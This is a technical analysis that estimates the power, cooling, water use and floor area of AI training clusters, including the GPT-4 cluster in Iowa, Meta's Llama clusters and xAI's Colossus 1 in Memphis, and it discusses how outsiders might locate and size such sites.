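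Floor area roughly indicates power, at least for older data centers. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) used a statistical model to fill in missing power capacities for US data centers. Floor area was by far the most useful input, and the model accounted for 77 percent of the variation in capacity. A model trained on conventional buildings would probably underestimate the capacity of an AI data center, whose racks use many times more power. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, lists the first Omaha building at 303,126 square feet (28,200 square meters) and 87 MW, or about 3 kW per square meter. Koopmanschap and Barten's example of 10 MW in a 2,000 square meter building comes to 5 kW per square meter. Floor area can therefore rule out an impossible estimate, like the 1.5 gigawatts in Wisconsin, but it can't replace a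 count of the cooling units.

A site's developed area can be many times larger than its building, because the site needs room for cooling equipment, substations and sometimes a power plant. An outline on a satellite image has to leave out land cleared for later phases, or it will overstate the size of the operating site.

Acreage is the least informative of the four. Cleanview lists the Omaha parcel at 457 acres (1.85 square kilometers), about 65 times the floor area of the first building. Epoch AI estimates that Google had no IT power running there at the start of 2024, 79 MW from April, 158 MW from November and 237 MW by mid-2026. Multiplying the acreage by a typical number of megawatts per acre would have given the same estimate each time.

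## The GPT-4 cluster in Iowa and other clusters of its time

In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Microsoft said this put it among the five most powerful supercomputers on public lists. The announcement did not say where the machine was, and *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023) reports that Microsoft also declined to tell the Associated Press.

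Ten thousand GPUs of that period would have needed roughly 5 or 6 MW, including cooling. A conventional data center could have held them with most of its capacity to spare, so the cluster could have been in almost any of Microsoft's larger buildings.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The cluster that trained it was in or near West Des Moines, Iowa. It is unclear how this cluster relates to the machine that Microsoft announced in May 2020. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4 trained on Nvidia's A100, which came out that same month, so the 2020 machine almost certainly used older GPUs. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* describes a custom system that Microsoft and OpenAI began developing in Iowa after they formed a partnership in 2019. Microsoft may have replaced or expanded the first machine there, or built the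 GPT-4 cluster separately.

### How many chips

OpenAI has not published the number of chips it used to train GPT-4, and the two best-known figures come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported about 25,000 A100s. A year later, Patel and Nishball reported about 20,000. Both reports put the run at 90 to 100 days and the training computation at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

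An analyst can test each count by working out how hard the chips would have had to work:

utilization = training computation / (number of chips × peak speed × running time)

The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table uses a 95-day run, or 8.2 million seconds.

| Number of A100s | Most they could compute in 95 days | Implied utilization | If the run took 100 or 90 days |
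|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42% | 40% or 44% |
| 25,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 34% | 32% or 35% |

Large training runs typically reach a utilization of 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so both counts are plausible. The lower count implies a utilization closer to the 38 to 43 percent that Meta measured for Llama 3, but Meta had newer chips and two more years of experience. A cluster of 10,000 A100s can be ruled out because it would have needed a utilization of 84 percent. If utilization was 30 to 50 percent and the run lasted 90 to 100 days, it needed about 16,000 to 30,000 A100s.

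This is a weak test, because the FLOP total, the length of the run and the chip counts all come from SemiAnalysis. The numbers are consistent with one another but could still all be wrong. Epoch AI bases its own estimate of GPT-4's training computation on secondhand reporting and grades it "speculative", its lowest confidence level, which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction.

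The later count of 20,000 A100s is probably a correction of the earlier 25,000, which still appears widely. Patel and Nishball put the whole cluster's peak speed at 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is what 20,000 A100s provide, so the lower count doesn't seem to cover only the part of the cluster that a run used.

### How much power

Nvidia rates the DGX A100, its server with eight of these chips, at 6.5 kW, or 813 W per GPU. Microsoft may have used a different server, but others with the same eight chips would need similar power. The rest of the estimate uses the same factors as the earlier calculation for H100s, namely 1.14 for switches, storage and other equipment, and a peak PUE of 1.2 for a large cloud company.

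| Level | 20,000 A100s | 25,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 16.3 MW | 20.3 MW |
| IT power | 18.5 MW | 23.2 MW |
| Facility power | 22 MW | 28 MW |

The cluster therefore needed about 19 to 23 MW of IT power, and up to 28 MW with cooling and electrical losses. That is near or slightly above the top of the range for a conventional data center. Patel and Nishball estimated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in about four days, but it would need six to eight times as much power.

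Epoch AI lists 19 MW of facility power for GPT-4, which corresponds to about 24,000 A100s. The figure also appears to match the IT power of 20,000 A100s, but this is a coincidence. Epoch AI's formula multiplies the chip's rated power (400 W for an A100) by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by a PUE of about 1.1. For 24,000 chips, the method in the table gives 27 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's figure is lower because its formula leaves out switches and storage, assumes a lower PUE, and allows less power for each server. These three differences are similar in size.

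The cluster's average draw was lower than any of these capacities. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that Nvidia servers average 75 percent of their rated power during training. Microsoft's data centers in Iowa had an average PUE of 1.16 in 2022, according to a Microsoft fact sheet (2023). With these values, the cluster and its cooling drew an average of 16 to 20 MW. Over 95 days that comes to 37 to 46 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 3,500 to 4,400 US homes use in a year.

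### Cooling and water

Microsoft cools its existing data centers in West Des Moines with outside air. Fans pull the air through the computer rooms and blow it out once it has picked up the servers' heat. On hot days, water evaporates into the incoming air and cools it first, a method called direct evaporative cooling. According to Microsoft's fact sheet, the sites use no water at temperatures below 29.4 °C (85 °F), so they need it for less than 10 percent of the year.

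A building of this kind can operate without chillers and cooling towers, so a satellite image would show few of the units that Epoch AI counts to estimate power. Water use is another possible basis for an estimate. According to figures that O'Brien and Fingerhut obtained from the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works, Microsoft's data centers there took in about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, the last full month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. That was about 6 percent of the water used in the district.

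Water absorbs about 2.43 megajoules per kilogram when it evaporates at around 30 °C, which limits how much heat this amount could have carried away.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallons to kilograms | 11.5 million × 3.79 | 43.5 million kg |
| Kilograms to heat | 43.5 million × 2.43 megajoules | 1.06 × 10¹⁴ joules |
| Heat to average power | divided by the 2.68 million seconds in July | 40 MW |

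The 40 MW is about twice the power of the GPT-4 cluster, but it covers all of Microsoft's data centers in the area, most of which had nothing to do with GPT-4. Some of the water also never evaporated. Microsoft (2025) says that water goes through the cooling system two to five times before the company discharges what is left, usually to the wastewater plant. If this means that the system takes in two to five times as much water as it discharges, half to four-fifths of the water evaporated, and the 40 MW falls to 20 to 32 MW.

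The sites' power could have exceeded even the full 40 MW, because outside air removed the heat without any water for much of the month. If it was hot enough to use water for only a quarter of the hours in July, evaporation could have absorbed up to 160 MW in those hours. Water use depends on the weather as well as the computing. O'Brien and Fingerhut note that Microsoft's data centers in Arizona consume far more water for the same computing.

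The ratio of water to electricity gives a better estimate of the sites' total size. According to Microsoft's fact sheet, its Iowa data centers used 0.19 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2022. At that rate, July's water alone implies at least 229 gigawatt-hours of IT energy over the year, or an average of at least 26 MW. The true figure is probably well above this, because June and August have hot days too. If July accounted for a third of the year's water, the average was 78 MW. These estimates would be 20 to 50 percent lower if Microsoft's ratio counts only the water that evaporates. Either way, the GPT-4 cluster's IT equipment, which drew 14 to 17 MW on average, was probably a large part of the computing at these sites but not all of it.

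At the same yearly average of 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour, the run itself would have used roughly 1.6 to 2 million gallons of water. But the run lasted 90 to 100 days and ended in August, so it took place mostly in the hot season. If the sites used all their water for the year during the run, the run's share would have been roughly 6 to 8 million gallons.

### Which buildings

By 2022 Microsoft had three data center campuses in West Des Moines, the first of which opened in 2012. The West Des Moines Chamber's *Microsoft Data Centers* repeats the city government's figures for the campuses' floor area when complete.

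| Campus | Floor area in square feet | Floor area in square meters |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 415,000 | 38,600 |
| Alluvion | 1,166,000 | 108,300 |
| Osmium | 1,700,000 | 157,900 |
| Total | 3,281,000 | 304,800 |

The total is about half the floor area of the Pentagon, and is a very loose upper limit on the area of the GPT-4 cluster. At the 3 kW per square meter of Google's first building in Omaha, a cluster with 22 to 28 MW of facility power would take up 7,400 to 9,300 square meters, or about 3 percent of the total. Older buildings with outside-air cooling may have much lower power density. At 1 kW per square meter, the cluster would need 22,000 to 28,000 square meters, still less than a tenth of the total.

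One building could have held the entire GPT-4 cluster. According to Madison County Development, the buildings planned for Osmium ranged from 23,800 to 54,200 square meters. In *Microsoft Expands Datacenter Presence in Iowa*, Janous and Williams describe Alluvion as a four-phase project, and each phase would average about 27,000 square meters.

No public evidence ties the cluster to one of these buildings, or even to one campus. Microsoft says buildings that could house the supercomputer already existed in 2019. That makes Mountain, Alluvion or an early part of Osmium more likely than the last phase of Osmium, which Microsoft planned to complete by 2022, according to CIO's *Microsoft’s Iowa data center cluster to reach 3.2M square feet*. Microsoft's article refers to "a cluster of datacenters", but the company's president spoke of a single data center.

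Later totals are even less useful as an upper bound. The local newspaper Business Record has counted nearly 3.9 million square feet of Microsoft data centers in West Des Moines, on more than 650 acres. That square footage is more than the planned total for the three campuses, so it probably includes buildings that opened after OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

### How the location became known

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, revealed the cluster's location in *Governing AI*, a speech he gave in Washington in May 2023. He said that GPT-4 "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines", in a data center that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI to train it. OpenAI had finished training the model nine months before the speech and released it two months before.

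Smith told the audience that everyone was talking about GPT-4 but "nobody asked where was this thing made". He added that Microsoft had been very open about it and had published information in 2020. But the 2020 announcement did not give the location, and a reporter asked about it at the time.

Local officials had published the campuses' size and how much tax Microsoft would pay, and the city had built roads and water mains for them. In a 2022 document, the water works said that it and the city would consider further Microsoft projects only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use. O'Brien and Fingerhut nevertheless found that few people in Iowa knew GPT-4 had been trained there. Steve Gaer, who was mayor when Microsoft arrived, told them that the company had been "pretty secretive" about its work at the sites.

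The campuses were conspicuous in this report's terms, but no outsider had identified them as the place where OpenAI trained its models. The cluster didn't make them conspicuous, because Microsoft had opened its first data center there seven years before it became OpenAI's partner, and the cluster went into existing buildings. An analyst comparing satellite images from before and after the installation might have found no difference outside. Neither Smith's speech nor Microsoft's later article gives the number of chips or the amount of power, so all the estimates above still depend on SemiAnalysis.

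### Other training runs of the period

GPT-4 needed several times as much power as most of the leading models before it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and facility power for some of the largest runs between 2020 and 2023. All were made with the same formula as the 19 MW estimate for GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training computation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
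| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 MW |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.4 MW |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 MW |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 MW |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 MW |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18 MW |

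Training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3 but only four times as much power. Power has also grown more slowly than computation across leading models, which Epoch AI attributes to more efficient chips, shorter number formats and longer training runs.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at several sites. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told the trade publication DCD that the run used several clusters at each site but would not say how many sites there were. He said Google did this so that training could continue if one site had a power failure, and so that it could use more chips than the space and power at a single site allowed.

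The chips were TPU v4s, which Google groups into pods of 4,096 with very fast connections. Inside a pod, each chip holds part of the model and constantly exchanges results with the others. Each pod trains a copy of the model on different data, and the pods combine their updates only after each step. This takes much less communication, so slower connections between buildings or sites are enough.

Epoch AI's researchers have published two very different power figures for this run. Cottier and colleagues estimated about 35 MW in 2024, more than for any other model in their data. Epoch AI's later table gives 18 MW, slightly less than for GPT-4. Both figures are for facility power but leave out network switches and storage. They use nearly the same PUE, about 1.1, so the difference must come from the number of chips or the power of each one.

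Google hasn't published the number of chips used to train Gemini. If the run used 14 pods, or about 57,000 chips, the 35 MW figure implies 555 W of server power per chip, and the 18 MW figure implies 288 W, of which the chip accounts for 158 W. According to DCD, the previous generation, the TPU v3, was rated at 450 W for the chip and 660 W with its memory and its share of the server. The higher figure for Gemini is therefore close to what a full server rating would give, as Cottier and colleagues intended. The lower one looks more like the power that the chips typically draw. A different number of chips would change the watts per chip but not the ratio between the two estimates.

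Cottier and colleagues' assumptions support this explanation. They assume TPU servers average 43 percent of their rated power during training, compared with 75 percent for Nvidia servers, which would reduce 35 MW of capacity to an average draw of 15 MW. So 35 MW is the better estimate of the capacity Google had to provide, and 18 MW is closer to what the run drew. By the same method, the GPT-4 cluster had a capacity of 18 to 22 MW, so Gemini's chips needed more total capacity, even if the two runs drew similar amounts of power.

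An outsider looking at any one Google site would have seen only part of that capacity. By these estimates, a pod needs 1.3 to 2.5 MW, so Google could have placed several in an existing data center without making the site much larger.

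## Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 clusters

Meta has published the chip counts, network layout and failure rates of the clusters that trained its Llama models, so estimates of the clusters' power don't depend on leaks, unlike estimates for GPT-4.

Meta's first large GPU clusters had about 4,000 GPUs each and trained the systems that rank posts and recommend videos. Even in 2022, a single job usually ran on 128 of them. According to Meta's history of its infrastructure, language models caused its largest jobs to grow to 2,000 GPUs and then 4,000 within weeks. Meta trained the first two generations of Llama on a separate research machine with 16,000 A100s, which would need about 15 MW of IT power at the same rate per chip as GPT-4's cluster. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest first-generation model took only 1.6 MW.

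### One cluster per building

Meta planned its next clusters to use all the power available in a single standard data center building, which it gives as typically "low 10s of megawatts". *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an overview by a Meta engineer, explains that power was the limit because Meta can hardly expand a building's power supply during the 20 to 30 years the building is in use, whereas it can replace the servers and network when it needs to.

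Meta built two of these clusters in late 2023 and announced in March 2024 that each had 24,576 H100s. One uses InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers, and the other uses a form of Ethernet. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, counts 3,072 servers in 1,536 racks for each cluster.

Meta's network engineers presented the layout in an August 2025 conference talk, @Scale's *Meta's DC Networks for Generative AI*. ZenML's summary of the talk, *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), describes a building with four data halls. Meta removed every non-AI server and put two of the cluster's eight pods in each hall.

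At Ardestani and colleagues' planning figure of 1.39 kW of IT power per H100, one of these clusters would need 34 MW. Epoch AI's factors give 36 MW. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) gives 30 MW for a rounded count of 24,000 GPUs. That is about what the servers alone would need at their rated power, so it may leave out switches and storage. All three estimates are roughly consistent with Meta's "low 10s" of megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 34 MW of IT power becomes 41 MW of facility power, about 1.5 to 2 times what the GPT-4 cluster needed.

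If the building's power density is between 1 and 3 kW per square meter, the range used for Microsoft's buildings in Iowa, it has 14,000 to 41,000 square meters of floor. At half a square meter each, the racks would cover only about 770 square meters of that, not counting the aisles.

Each rack holds two servers, half as many as Nvidia recommends for its own version of the server, and needs about 20 kW if Meta's servers draw as much as Nvidia's. Air can cool racks of that density. Meta's traditional data centers have no facility-wide liquid cooling, and Meta designs its buildings without compressor-cooled air conditioning, so satellite images would probably show no chillers.

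According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the training speed of the largest Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs ran slightly slower in the midday heat.

### The Llama 3.1 405B run

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on the Ethernet cluster and smaller Llama 3 models on the InfiniBand one. Meta lists one setup with 8,192 GPUs and two with 16,384.

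At 1.39 kW per GPU, 16,384 H100s need 23 MW of IT power, or 27 MW with cooling and losses. Epoch AI's estimate of 22 MW of facility power is lower for the same reasons as its GPT-4 estimate.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's training run used 1.8 times as much computation as GPT-4's but only 16 percent more power. In the main stage, Meta's 16,384 GPUs averaged about 400 trillion FLOP per second each. At that speed, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the run would take 67 days without interruption. The actual run took longer because Meta did some of the training on half as many GPUs.

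Estimating the run's power from the cluster's size alone would have given a figure 50% too high. In October, Meta (2024) wrote that it was training its models on both clusters, which could mean separate jobs or one job across the two. If it was one job, an estimate that still assumed 16,000 GPUs could have been too low by a factor of three.

### Power swings

During this run, Meta's engineers saw the data center's power use swing by tens of megawatts. They attribute the swings to GPUs waiting while the job saves a copy of the model, GPUs waiting for data from one another, and the whole job starting or stopping. Ontiveros and colleagues give typical durations for similar events.

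| Event | Effect on power | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a batch | Rises during calculations and falls during data transfers | Milliseconds |
| Saving or restoring a copy of the model | Can drop to near zero | Milliseconds |
| Slow connections between GPUs | GPUs sit idle | Up to a few seconds |
| End of a run | Large drop | Until another job starts |

Measurements from Brookhaven allow a rough check on the size of the swings. A server there drew 7.9 kW while training a language model and 1.9 kW when idle. The Llama run used up to 2,048 servers, so if all of them went from training to idle, power would fall by 12 MW, or by 17 MW if they had been drawing their full rating. For all 3,072 servers in the cluster, the drop would be 18 to 25 MW. Meta's description therefore fits the whole cluster better than the run alone, though the cooling fans may add to the swing.

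Large drops in power were frequent. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions to the training job, almost nine a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

Power companies find such changes hard to follow because a fossil fuel plant can adjust its output by only 5 to 50 MW per minute. Engineers responded by adding a setting called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup" to PyTorch, the software that Meta and many others use for training. It makes GPUs do useless calculations to keep their power use steady. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site.

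The power swings could also help identify a training cluster. Ontiveros and colleagues cite a Google chart in which an AI data center's load fluctuates by about 15 MW and a cloud data center's by 1.5 MW. A utility that records a building's power every second could probably tell the two apart, even if they look the same in satellite images. Running useless calculations or smoothing the load with batteries would make the pattern harder to see.

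### 129,000 GPUs in five existing buildings

Meta's next cluster was five times as large. The company usually builds its data centers in regions, which are groups of five or more identical buildings in one place. Meta emptied five buildings that were in use and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months.

According to Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit*, a report on a talk by a Meta vice president, Meta moved the buildings' existing workloads elsewhere, dug trenches for new fiber-optic cables, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move racks. Converge Digest dates the cluster to 2023, but that is almost certainly too early, because Meta was training on its two smaller clusters in October 2024. Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) says only that the company went from 4,000 to 129,000 GPUs per cluster in less than two years.

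According to ZenML, the five buildings have 20 data halls. Meta used one for storage and other supporting machines and put two "AI zones", groups of 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs, in each of the other 19. The 38 zones would need to average about 3,400 GPUs to reach 129,000, slightly more than the 3,072 in a Llama 3 pod.

Two GPUs in this cluster can be 3 kilometers apart. Light takes about 15 microseconds to travel that far through fiber, and every switch adds delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages took 7 times as long between racks in one zone as between GPUs in the same rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

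Meta made up for some of this with more bandwidth. In the Llama 3 cluster, the links between pods could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the pods' own networks could handle, while in the new cluster the links between zones and between buildings could carry more than a third. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also divided the work to suit the distances, with a method that resembles Google's for Gemini. Each copy of the model occupies thousands of GPUs in one building, and only the updates travel between buildings.

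If no two GPUs are more than 3 kilometers apart, the cluster covers at most about 7 square kilometers, the area of a circle with that diameter. The real area is probably much smaller, because the buildings stand side by side and cables rarely run in a straight line.

### Could five buildings supply the power?

At 1.39 kW each, 129,000 H100s need about 180 MW of IT power, or about 215 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

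| Basis | IT power of five buildings |
|---|---|
| One 24,576-GPU cluster per building, at 34 MW | 171 MW |
| The same, at Ontiveros and colleagues' 30 MW | 150 MW |
| Meta's later cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs, also in five buildings | 150 MW |

All three are 5 to 17 percent below 180 MW. The buildings may differ in capacity, but Meta may also have allowed less power per GPU. If the servers drew 7.9 kW during training, as the one at Brookhaven did, the cluster would use about 145 MW of IT power, which is below even the lowest estimate. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* supports the second explanation. Meta often installs more equipment than a building could power if everything ran at its maximum, and software limits the servers' power when demand gets too high.

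The cluster's IT capacity was therefore probably between 150 and 180 MW. Meta's description of a building as "low 10s of megawatts" can't mean much less than 30 MW here. At 20 MW per building, each H100 and its share of everything else would have had 775 W, barely more than the chip's 700 W rating.

### How much of the cluster Llama 4 used

The cluster was far larger than the known Llama 4 runs required. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. The model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 5 million GPU-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training, for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. One of the 2023 clusters could have supplied that many GPU-hours in under two weeks with all its GPUs running continuously.

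Meta said in its announcement that it was pre-training Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, which is too many for one of the 24,576-GPU buildings but only a quarter of the new cluster. Epoch AI estimates that this run drew 43 MW. Meta never released Behemoth, and Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that the company abandoned it because of poor performance.

| Run or cluster | H100s | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
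| Llama 3.1 405B run | 16,384 | 23 MW | 27 MW |
| One of the 2023 clusters | 24,576 | 34 MW | 41 MW |
| Llama 4 Behemoth run | 32,000 | 44 MW | 53 MW |
| Largest test that Salpekar and colleagues report | 98,000 | 136 MW | 163 MW |
| Five-building cluster | 129,000 | 179 MW | 215 MW |

The table uses 1.39 kW per GPU and a peak PUE of 1.2 for every row, so the power estimates in the last two rows may be somewhat too high for the reasons above.

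Meta did run much larger jobs. ZenML's summary says that Llama 4 training began on 32,000 GPUs and that the same workload later grew to about 100,000. It does not name the model or say how long the larger job ran. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs for a model with 2 trillion parameters, the same number as Behemoth, so it was probably Behemoth or a close relative. They report only one experiment with 98,000 GPUs, which tested how quickly training recovers from failures.

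A larger run would have gained Meta little at first because failures would have interrupted it so often. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the job took up to 10 minutes. That could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 97 percent at 32,000 GPUs. Three times as many GPUs would therefore have done only about 1.4 times as much useful work.

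Failures at this scale also make the power swings larger. If all 98,000 GPUs went idle whenever one failed, the cluster's power would drop by more than 70 MW about three times an hour. Salpekar and colleagues instead restarted only the copy of the model that contained the failed GPU while the other copies continued training. In the 98,000-GPU experiment, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and would raise useful training time to 80 percent.

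### What outsiders could have noticed

Meta assembled a cluster of more than 100 MW without constructing a new building. The five buildings it used already had the power supply, and Meta's account mentions no new cooling plant. Judging by Converge Digest's report, the main outdoor work was digging trenches between buildings, which satellite images might show for a few weeks. An analyst estimating the campus's power from its generators or substations would probably have got the same answer before and after the conversion.

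The campus is conspicuous because of its size, but as in West Des Moines, that was true before the AI cluster arrived. Meta could empty the buildings and move their other work elsewhere partly because it has tens of regions and designs its services to keep working if one fails completely.

Meta did not name a site in its announcement of the two 2023 clusters or in its account of the 129,000-GPU cluster. The 129,000-GPU cluster must be in a region with at least five buildings, which narrows the search, but Meta describes that as its usual design.

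Meta says a whole data center region supplies only a small fraction of a gigawatt, so replacing the servers in existing buildings would not be enough for Prometheus, its planned one-gigawatt cluster. It is therefore adding weatherproof tents and space in neighboring data centers.

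## xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI, which launched in July 2023, put its cluster in an empty factory whose grid connection was far too small for it, while Microsoft and Meta used data centers they already owned and powered. xAI made up the shortfall with gas turbines, and much of what outsiders know about the site comes from the dispute over them.

Colossus 1 is in a former Electrolux home appliance factory in an industrial park in southwest Memphis. According to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*, a property investor bought the factory in December 2023 for $35 million. xAI arrived in March 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what xAI installed, based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings.

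| Date | GPUs | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 H100s | 25,000 | 35 MW | 49 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW | 195 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW | 389 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | The same, plus 30,000 B200s in GB200 systems | 276,000 | 340 MW | 476 MW |
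| September 17 to October 19, 2025 | Probably the same, but not all usable | 209,000 | 268 MW | 375 MW |
| From November 7, 2025 | As in July | 276,000 | 340 MW | 476 MW |

The last column uses Epoch AI's usual factor for a company like xAI. The 30,000 newest GPUs are 13 percent of the chips but provide 28 percent of the computing capacity and use 18 percent of the IT power.

xAI built the first 100,000-GPU cluster in 122 days. Lockwood notes that training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived.

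In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which it described as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. The 300 MW must be IT power, because if it were facility power, each GPU would have less than 1 kW for itself and its share of the servers and network, and an H100 alone is rated at 700 W. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* cites a SpaceX filing that gives the price as $1.25 billion a month, though the agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2, xAI's larger site nearby.

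### 100,000 GPUs on a 50 MW connection

In July 2024 the factory had 8 MW of grid power, according to Tom's Hardware, enough to run and cool about 4,000 H100s. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), raised this to 50 MW over the summer, enough for about 26,000. That was roughly the number installed on August 11, but only a quarter of the number installed three weeks later.

Gas turbines supplied most of the rest. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted at least 18 turbines in a letter to the county health department that August, written on behalf of four local and environmental groups (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*). Four had a capacity of 16 MW each, and the other 14 reportedly had 2.5 MW each, for a total of 99 MW.

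With the grid's 50 MW, the site therefore had about 149 MW, well short of the 195 MW it would need at full capacity. But the calculation for 100,000 H100s training a language model gave an average draw of 78 percent of capacity, which here is 152 MW, so all the GPUs could just about have trained at once, with no power in reserve. Three more turbines on the site were apparently not yet running.

xAI had asked the utility for 150 MW. This is close to the IT power of 100,000 H100s, so the request left little for cooling. An analyst who knew only the 150 MW would have estimated 77,000 GPUs by treating it as facility power, or 108,000 by treating it as IT power. The true number was between the two.

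### Power balances for 2025 and 2026

The next table compares the site's needs with its supply in spring 2025, when the turbines were most numerous, and in May 2026.

| | April to May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 200,000 | 230,000 |
| Facility power at capacity | 389 MW | 476 MW |
| Likely draw with every GPU training | 303 MW | 371 MW |
| Grid supply | 150 MW, with 150 MW more requested | 300 MW |
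| Gas turbines | 35, perhaps 140 to 290 MW | 12, about 198 MW |
| Grid and turbines together | 290 to 440 MW | 498 MW |
| Batteries | 168 Tesla Megapacks | 119 Tesla Megapacks |

The grid figure for 2025 is firm because MLGW (2025) published a breakdown of 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one that xAI had paid for. Cleanview inferred the 300 MW for 2026 from satellite images of the next substation, though Epoch AI also saw cables running from that substation to the building in February 2026.

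The turbines' total capacity in 2025 depends on how many were large. If they were the same two sizes as in August 2024 and still included the four 16 MW units, they could supply about 140 MW. With 15 large units, the number xAI had requested a permit for, they could supply 290 MW.

The 2025 power balance confirms that xAI used the turbines as a main source of power. The grid could cover only half of what 200,000 GPUs would draw in training, so the turbines had to supply the other half, about 150 MW. Five large units and 30 small ones would have been enough, and 12 large ones would have covered the full capacity.

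The number of turbines running can't be worked out from the power balance. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. This was consistent with the balance, since 15 large turbines plus the grid come to 390 MW, almost exactly what the site needed at capacity. Thermal images later that month showed more than 30 turbines operating.

In July 2025, xAI had just installed its newest GPUs, and Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies 476 MW for the facility. The grid still supplied only 150 MW. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that at least 24 turbines were on the site on July 1, a day before the county permitted 15. The company later removed the rest. The 15 permitted turbines and the grid could then supply about 397 MW, some 80 MW less than the implied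 476 MW. That would still cover the likely draw of 371 MW, so the site could have trained on every GPU, but not with every component at its rated power. The site may also have reached 340 MW a few months later than Epoch AI estimates.

In May 2026 supply exceeds the need by 22 MW, or 5 percent. The margin grows to 90 MW if the peak PUE is 1.2, which is possible because xAI had changed its cooling by then. Even at that PUE, the site would draw more than the grid's 300 MW with every GPU training, so it would also need power from the turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, described the 15 permitted turbines as a secondary emergency backup. The grid alone might be enough if Anthropic uses most of the GPUs to answer users' requests, which takes less power.

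Batteries can't make up a lasting power shortfall, because they only return electricity that the site has already drawn or generated. xAI uses them mainly to smooth the load. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), an article sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, reports that engineers used Megapack batteries to absorb the same kind of rapid power swings that Meta saw in its Llama training runs.

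The batteries also help the site meet its agreement to cut its use of grid power when regional demand is high. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* mentions more than 240 batteries that would let the facility leave the grid completely at such times. The published figures don't settle whether it could. Cleanview lists 324 MW for the 168 Megapacks of 2025 (1.9 MW each) but only 120 MW for the 119 of 2026 (1 MW each). At the lower rating, the 2026 batteries and turbines could supply 318 MW until the batteries ran out, so xAI would have to slow or stop some of the GPUs. With 240 batteries at 1.9 MW, it could keep everything running for a time.

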